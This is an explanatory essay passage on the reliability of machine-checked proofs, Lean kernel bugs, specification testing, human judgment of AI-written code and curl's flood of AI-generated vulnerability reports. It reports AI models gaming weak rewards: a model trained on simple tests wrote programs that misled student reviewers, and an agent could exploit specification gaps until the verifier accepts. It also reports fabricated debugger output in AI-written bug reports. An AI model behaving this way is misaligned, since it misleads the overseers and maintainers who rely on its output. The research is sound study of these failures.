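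The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps:

```
(2^64 − 1) + 24 = 2^64 + 23, which wraps to 23
```

The runtime reserves 23 bytes and then lets the program read far more than that into them. This is the same kind of mistake as the midpoint calculation in binary search, but it is in software that the proved program depends on.

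The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. However, its tools mainly detected crashes and memory misuse, so they were unlikely to catch a file that decompressed to the wrong contents. The agent credited Lean's type system with preventing memory errors, so the result may be evidence for the language more than for the theorems.

### How much the absence of bugs in proved code shows

All three studies support the view that proofs work where people apply them. Fonseca and colleagues add that four widely used systems without proofs had 12 reported protocol bugs in one year. They caution against comparing the totals, because those systems are much larger and have many more users. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objects that the fair comparison is with other methods of checking that take the same effort. None of the three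 studies includes that comparison, so they can't show whether writing proofs was the best use of the developers' time.

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the good record to redundancy. A proved component fails only if its code contains a bug and the specification or the verifier has a gap that hides that bug. These two mistakes will rarely coincide if people make them independently. IronFleet's incomplete specification did no harm because the programmers had handled repeated messages anyway.

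This reasoning is weaker for code that a model writes. An agent that keeps changing its program until the verifier accepts it may arrive at one that passes because of a gap in the specification. It may do so before it finds a correct program, even if a careful programmer would never exploit that gap.

### False proofs that passed the checker

Kleppmann's claim that false proofs can hardly get past a checker was too strong for Lean. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed refutation of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Both Lean and an independent checker called Nanoda accepted it, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*. The proof exploited an error in how Lean's kernel handled certain data types. Lean (2026) explains that Nanoda had a different, unrelated error instead, and that a single proof could exploit both. Listing the proof's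 axioms would not have exposed the problem, because the resulting contradiction depended on none, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844*.

Six days before that repair, Lean (2026) had fixed another kernel bug, found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Lean (2026) fixed three more errors that made it possible to prove a contradiction, which a researcher at OpenAI had found with the company's internal models. Two were in the kernel, and the third was a counter in the runtime that could overflow. Nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the false proof based on one of the kernel errors, so a second checker can share a mistake just as a second model judge can. Another independent checker, lean4lean, probably did not have that error.

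All three September faults require a specially constructed input. A model that makes an ordinary wrong step is very unlikely to trigger one by accident, and people who check only their own proofs face little risk. The risk is greater when a proof comes from an untrusted source, or from a model under strong pressure to get something accepted. Lean's developers recommend a separate tool, comparator, for proofs that may have been written to deceive. The September fixes also show the benefit of a small kernel, since its developers can repair an error once for every future proof.

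### Testing a specification

People can test a specification, much as they test a program, by checking that it rejects outputs they know to be wrong. For sorting, the outputs [], [1, 3] and [1, 1, 3] are three such tests for the input [3, 1, 3]. The tests should also include correct outputs, because a specification that rejects everything would pass these three. Tests like these exposed the wrong specifications in Verus-SpecGym.

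Fonseca and colleagues automated a related method, negative testing, which damages the program instead of its output. Their tool randomly changes conditions, blocks updates or removes statements, then runs the verifier again. If the damaged program still passes, the original code may have done something that the specification should have required. In tests on three IronFleet functions, the tool took an average of 18 attempts for one function, 377 for another and 8,015 for the third to find a change that disabled the protection against repeated messages and still passed. The researchers had chosen the functions knowing what was missing, so a search without that knowledge could take much longer.

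Their other method is to prove something about the specification that ought to be false. They combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that one request could leave the counter at any value. A programmer who expects an "add 1" request to raise the counter by 1 can see from this that the specification allows the request to be executed more than once.

The verifier also needs tests, such as one that checks that it rejects a program asserting "false". Running this test in the actual build system would have revealed the fault in IronFleet's build tool. Together, the researchers' tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs in their study, but they developed the tests after finding those bugs, so we can't use this figure to predict how many new bugs the tests would catch.

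### Proofs that nobody reads

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that formal proofs of programs deserve less trust than they appear to. They said mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process of reading the proof, discussing it with colleagues, simplifying it and using the result in other work, which brings errors to light. They argued that nobody would do this for proofs about programs, because those proofs are long and dull, and that a computer's message that a program is "verified" would be no substitute.

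One reply is that nobody needs to read a proof if a machine can check every step. In *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues think mathematics could benefit from such checks too. They see a striking difference between the definition of a proof and what mathematicians accept in practice, and hope proof assistants can help close it. Another reply is the record of verified software. Forty years after the paper, a post on Lipton's own blog, *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), quoted the finding that CompCert lacked the middle-stage bugs found in other compilers.

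The three authors were right that people would not read the proofs. Spiwack's agent produced a proof file of more than 7,000 lines, and he says he doesn't know what is going on in it. When a proof took a long time, he could not tell whether the agent was lost or the proof was badly organised. But the social process hasn't disappeared. Kumar published his false proof, Kiran Gopinathan reported the bug behind it, and others have written independent checkers whose results can be compared with Lean's.

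Theorem statements need the same attention, and they are easy to overlook among thousands of lines of proof. Spiwack recommends keeping the important statements visually separate, with at most trivial proofs beside them, so that a reader notices when an agent changes one. He admits he did not do this in his own project.

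## People who rely on judgments of code they cannot check

Spiwack could have read his agent's code if he had taken the time, but many people who depend on code can't read it. A biologist may use an analysis script from a coding agent, and a shop owner may rely on a generated program to calculate taxes. They get a judgment about whether the code is correct, with an explanation, and have to decide what other evidence to ask for. Programmers are in a similar position when they have ten minutes to check a long program.

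### Programs trained to pass simple tests

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training can make wrong programs harder for people to recognise. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a model to produce more of what people approve of. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train on. In a pilot study, people judged a program by writing an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded a seven-billion-parameter model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for a task. The tasks came from APPS, a collection of programming problems with about 34 tests each.

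Ten students who knew Python then judged programs that the model had written before and after this training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for answers that were right and confident.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Students' judgments that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that students approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |
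| Average time per program | 540 s | 558 s |

The students' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points after the training, although the share of correct programs barely changed. Guessing at random would have given them an error rate of 50 per cent. They spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless.

One of the tasks can show why simple tests fail. People in a queue each hold a note of 25, 50 or 100 roubles and want a ticket for 25. The clerk starts with no money and must serve them in order. The program has to say whether the clerk can always give change. Here is a wrong solution, much simpler than the ones in the study:

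```
cash = 0
for note in queue:
    if cash < note - 25: answer "no" and stop
    cash = cash + 25
answer "yes"
```

| Queue | Can the clerk give change? | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 50 | yes | yes |
| 25, 100 | no | no |
| 25, 50, 50 | no | yes |

The program tracks how much money the clerk has, but not which notes. In the last queue, the clerk gives the only 25 to the second person and is left with a single 50, which can't be used as change for the third. Someone who tests the program on only the first two queues will approve it.

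After the training, the model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests that a student wrote, whereas its earlier wrong programs typically failed the first test. One of the new programs passed all four of a student's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the tests in APPS. The new programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the out-of-range accesses that students looked for first.

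The study provides less evidence about explanations than its title suggests, because the students saw programs without any explanation. The reward also came from tests instead of people. The model learned to pass simple tests, and the students relied on simple tests too, so the result resembles what happens when an agent revises a patch against its own weak tests. The sample was also small. Nine of the ten students made more errors after the model's training, but the p-value was 0.049, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

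The researchers also trained the model with a reward for passing all the tests. It then wrote correct programs more often, and false approvals rose much less. Most of the harm therefore came from the weak reward rather than reward-based training itself.

### A dispute about persuasive arguments

A second experiment by Wen and colleagues comes closer to testing explanations. It gave 35 people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long text, along with the model's argument for that answer. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent after the model was trained with one reward, and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent after it was trained with another.

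In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the set-up caused much of this. The training code cut the texts so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that assigned the rewards didn't see the text, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was correct.

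Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two rewards with the full texts, a newer model and a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas the original training had not improved it. When they hid and shortened the texts again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall. The missing text therefore can't be the only cause of the original result, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the newer model from that of the prompt. They did not repeat the human judgments, so nobody knows how often people would have approved the repaired model's wrong answers.

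The programming experiment had a milder form of the problem. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the task descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, says it would be somewhat surprising if this explained most of the effect on the students.

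In that version, Wen's team replies that such cuts are common in training software, and that the team hid the text from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. Many people do lack that time. But the paper had presented its results as a consequence of ordinary training without mentioning the cuts, so readers could not judge how ordinary the training was.

### What readers make of written reasoning

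People also misjudge which parts of a model's reasoning mattered. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for school mathematics problems, and had the model regenerate a later one. If the later sentence changed in meaning, they concluded that it depended on the removed sentence. They then showed 80 people with university degrees a later sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which of the four it depended on.

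The readers were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Nobody scored above 48 per cent. A technical education, experience with AI and extra time made no measurable difference. Even when at least half the readers chose the same answer, it was right only about 40 per cent of the time.

In one of the problems, James runs three sprints of 60 metres three times a week, and the question is how far he runs in a week. Readers had to choose the earlier sentence that explained "Each sprint is 60 meters". The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began the later one with "So first, maybe I should find". A natural but incorrect choice is the earlier sentence that repeats the problem and mentions the 60 metres.

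This example also shows a limit of the test, which doesn't measure whether the final answer changed. The model may have changed only the order in which it set out the facts. A reader who chose the sentence about 60 metres would then have misread how the model wrote its text, but could still have judged correctly whether the argument was valid. The study therefore provides evidence about unfaithful explanations, as does the finding by Tutek and colleagues that readers' ratings barely matched the effect of erasing a sentence, but it doesn't measure how well people find wrong steps.

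A clear explanation can also be inaccurate. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), Pal, Bau and Singh gave one model's reasoning to other models after removing any stated answer. On medical calculations, sharing reasoning raised agreement between models from 25 per cent to as much as 66 per cent, and some of the added agreement was on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B was right 43 per cent of the time with its own reasoning, but 24 per cent with reasoning from a much smaller model.

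Fifteen researchers in computing or healthcare rated reasoning from four set-ups, two of which combined several models. Other models that used this reasoning were right 38 to 40 per cent of the time, whichever set-up it came from. But the researchers found the reasoning from two of the set-ups significantly clearer than that of GPT-OSS-20B. Many of them lacked the medical knowledge to do the calculations, so they could not check the explanations they were judging. The study covers only four set-ups and no code, but it gives little reason to take clarity as a sign of accuracy.

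### What an acceptance is worth

To interpret a verdict, a person who can't assess the explanation needs to know more than how often the judge is wrong. In Ugare and Chandra's study, the agent using their template accepted 93.0 per cent of equivalent patches and 17.1 per cent of non-equivalent ones. Suppose someone uses this agent to compare each of 1,000 new patches with one known to be correct, so that an equivalent patch is also correct. The number of wrong patches the agent accepts depends on how many of the 1,000 are correct.

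| Right patches among 1,000 | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Share of accepted patches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 900 × 0.930 = 837 | 100 × 0.171 = 17.1 | 17.1 / 854.1 = 2.0% |
| 500 | 500 × 0.930 = 465 | 500 × 0.171 = 85.5 | 85.5 / 550.5 = 15.5% |
| 100 | 100 × 0.930 = 93 | 900 × 0.171 = 153.9 | 153.9 / 246.9 = 62.3% |

The judge is the same in every row. Its acceptances are reliable if most patches are right, but most of them are mistakes if only a tenth of patches are right. Its rejections become more reliable as the share of right patches falls. With 900 right patches, the judge rejects 63 of them and about 83 wrong ones, so 43 per cent of its rejections are false alarms. With 100 right patches, fewer than 1 per cent are.

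Odds make the calculation easier. An acceptance multiplies the odds that a patch is right by 93.0 / 17.1, or about 5.4:

```
900 right, 100 wrong:   odds 9 to 1   ->  49 to 1
500 right, 500 wrong:   odds 1 to 1   ->  5.4 to 1
100 right, 900 wrong:   odds 1 to 9   ->  0.6 to 1
```

For at most one in 100 accepted patches to be wrong, the odds that a patch is right must be at least 99 to 1 after the judge accepts it. That requires odds of about 18 to 1 before the judge sees it, which means about 95 per cent of the patches must already be right.

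The 17.1 per cent figure is uncertain because it comes from 12 errors on 70 pairs. The true rate could plausibly be from 10 to 28 per cent. If half the patches were right, that range would mean that between 10 and 23 per cent of the accepted ones were wrong.

The rate also depends on who writes the code. Training the model that wrote the code on simple tests raised the students' false approvals by 18.3 percentage points, and training a model to satisfy a particular judge might similarly raise that judge's false approvals. If the agent's rate rose by the same amount, to 35.4 per cent, the share of wrong patches in the middle row would rise from 15.5 to 27.6 per cent.

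People who can't read code rarely know what share of patches is correct. They can pay an expert to check a random sample of the accepted ones. If all 60 patches in a sample are correct, then by the 3/n rule for tests without a failure, probably fewer than 5 per cent of the accepted patches are wrong. The sample has to come from the kind of work the person requests, because the share of correct patches may be much lower for harder tasks.

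### Evidence that needs no knowledge of code

If a model labels a program incorrect, the user can ask for a counterexample. For the ticket program, this would be the queue 25, 50, 50, with the program's answer and the right answer. Anyone can lay out three banknotes and see that the clerk cannot give the third customer change. As with any counterexample, ordinary software still has to confirm that the queue is permitted and that the program answers "yes".

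A user who is told that a program is correct has no counterexample to ask for, but can still confirm how the program behaves on particular examples. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) presents TiCoder, a tool built for this purpose. One request in the paper was for a function that recognises "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". This wording leaves unclear whether the function should accept aa_bb_cc, and a model may write some programs that accept it and others that reject it.

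TiCoder has a model write several programs and several tests, then runs every program on every test. It asks the user about the test that divides the programs most evenly into those that pass and those that fail. A test's score is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger. If two of five programs pass and three fail, the score is 2/3. If all five pass, the score is 0 because the test doesn't distinguish between them. If the user says, for example, that the function should reject aa_bb_cc, TiCoder discards every program that accepts it.

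Fifteen programmers tried this on three small tasks. Each task had five programs, only one of which was right. In one condition, the programmers saw all five immediately. In another, they first said whether two proposed test results were right. In the third, they supplied the two results themselves. Each programmer worked once in each condition.

| | Correct choices (0 to 1) | Average time | Reported mental load (0 to 100) |
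|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0.40 | 328 s | 45.5 |
| Confirming or rejecting results | 0.84 | 284 s | 28.0 |
| Supplying results | 0.64 | 254 s | 29.5 |

Both kinds of question significantly reduced the reported load. For correct choices, only the improvement from 0.40 to 0.84 was statistically significant.

People found it easier to confirm a result than to work one out. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list [1, 2, 4, 6], the answer is 0. Everyone who saw the proposed answer 0 confirmed it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might not have noticed the mistake if the tool had proposed 3. In another task, however, everyone who judged two wrong proposals rejected them. If a user replies incorrectly, TiCoder discards every correct program, so the researchers recommend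 letting users skip a question.

This evidence is encouraging for people who can't read code, but it is indirect. The participants were programmers, and after answering the questions they still had to choose among three or four programs, which they could run. The researchers also picked tasks where the tests would expose some of the faults.

A simulation without this final choice gives a better idea of what the questions can achieve alone. The benchmark's own correct program answered them, so the replies were always right. After five yes-or-no answers, the top-ranked program from GPT-4-turbo was correct for 81 per cent of the HumanEval problems, compared with 63 per cent without questions. Nearly a fifth of the chosen programs were still wrong. (The paper's abstract gives an average gain of about 46 points across all models when users also correct wrong results, but the figures in its results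 table average about 34.)

A short specification in plain words, with a machine-checked proof, could cover every input instead of a few examples. The user then has to judge the specification. Here are two candidates for the ticket program:

> A. The answer is "yes" exactly when the clerk holds at least as much money as the change due at every turn.
>
> B. The answer is "yes" exactly when the clerk can serve everyone in order, making each person's change from the notes then in the till.

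Both sound reasonable, but the wrong program above satisfies A, so a proof checker would rightly accept a proof that it does. The two differ on the queue 25, 50, 50. When the third person reaches the clerk, the clerk holds 50 roubles and owes 25 in change, so A requires "yes" and B requires "no". A user who has decided what should happen in a few such cases can test a specification against them before anyone attempts a proof.

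The checker checks the program against a formal statement, but the user reads a plain-language translation of that statement. If the model that wrote the program also wrote the statement and its translation, the translation may describe B while the formal statement specifies A. Evaluating the formal statement on the user's examples, which software can do, would expose this mismatch. For subtler gaps in a specification, the user needs someone who can read the formal language and did not write the program.

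### What unchecked claims cost the maintainers of curl

A false approval mainly harms the people who use the program, while an unchecked claim that a program is wrong burdens whoever has to investigate it. The maintainers of curl, a program and library for transferring data over networks, have documented this burden in unusual detail. *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) repeats the project's usual estimate that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations.

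In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Stenberg (2025) describes how curl, the project he founded, handles reports of security flaws. In September 2025, its team of seven experienced maintainers received three or four reports a week. Assessing a report took from hours to several days and usually occupied several maintainers. Most reports did not describe a real security problem.

At that time curl paid between 500 and 10,000 dollars for a confirmed flaw, according to LWN, a news site for free software. Language models had made it easy to write a report that looked professional. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, shows one that described a crash in a function that doesn't exist. The report included a fabricated session from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program, and fabricated contents of the processor's registers.

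Stenberg first tried making people declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Banning people failed because they could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only somewhat. The project stopped offering rewards at the end of January 2026. It wrote in a notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, that rewards gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems.

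The invented reports then became rare, but the workload grew. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg's April blog post, says that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15 to 16 per cent were confirmed vulnerabilities. By late May, the team was receiving more than one report a day, and Stenberg's wife had begun to worry about his working hours (Stenberg, quoted in Willison 2026). In July, the project temporarily stopped taking vulnerability reports, according to the security company AISLE (2026).

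Better reports can take more work to handle than bad ones. The maintainers can quickly dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist, but they have to investigate a detailed and mostly accurate one. Several people may also run the same tools and report the same finding. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Daniel's week* of 24 October that reports arrived at about ten a day for several days that month. If each took three hours, the team would need 30 hours of work a day, or nearly four people working on reports full-time. The project decided that from 26 October it would handle flaws of low or medium severity in public and keep only more serious ones private until it had fixed them.

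Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, writes that reports written with AI are now typically correct, though far too wordy. He rejects some people's advice that the maintainers ignore anything written with AI, because ignoring real flaws would leave users vulnerable.

Even reports with evidence that runs need human judgment. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes an email that arrived on 5 November from a scanning service run by Anthropic, in which the project had enrolled. The email reported 45 vulnerabilities, with code to reproduce them and in many cases a suggested repair. The maintainers classified them as follows:

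| Maintainers' assessment | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real fault, but only five of these faults were vulnerabilities. Code that reproduces a fault can prove that curl misbehaves. Whether an attacker could use the fault depends on how other programs call curl and what its documentation allows, and the maintainers had to work that out themselves. One report was completely wrong, and someone who trusted its explanation and applied its suggested repair would have replaced safe code with code containing the vulnerability the report described.

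AISLE says that 28 of the 29 findings it sent to curl in August were valid. In the company's press release, Stenberg credits its skilled staff as well as its software. The release doesn't define "valid". If the term includes ordinary bugs, the comparable figure for Anthropic's scanner is 41 of 45, so the difference may be small. But AISLE did more of the checking itself, which left less for the maintainers to do.

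Proposed changes to curl's code create the same kind of work. In October, Stenberg noted a steep rise in changes written with AI. Many contributors submitted long generated explanations instead of writing in their own words. He suspects that some did so because they didn't understand the change their agent had made. The maintainers had to check both the code and the explanation. The project now allows each contributor only two open proposals at a time, whether or not they use AI.
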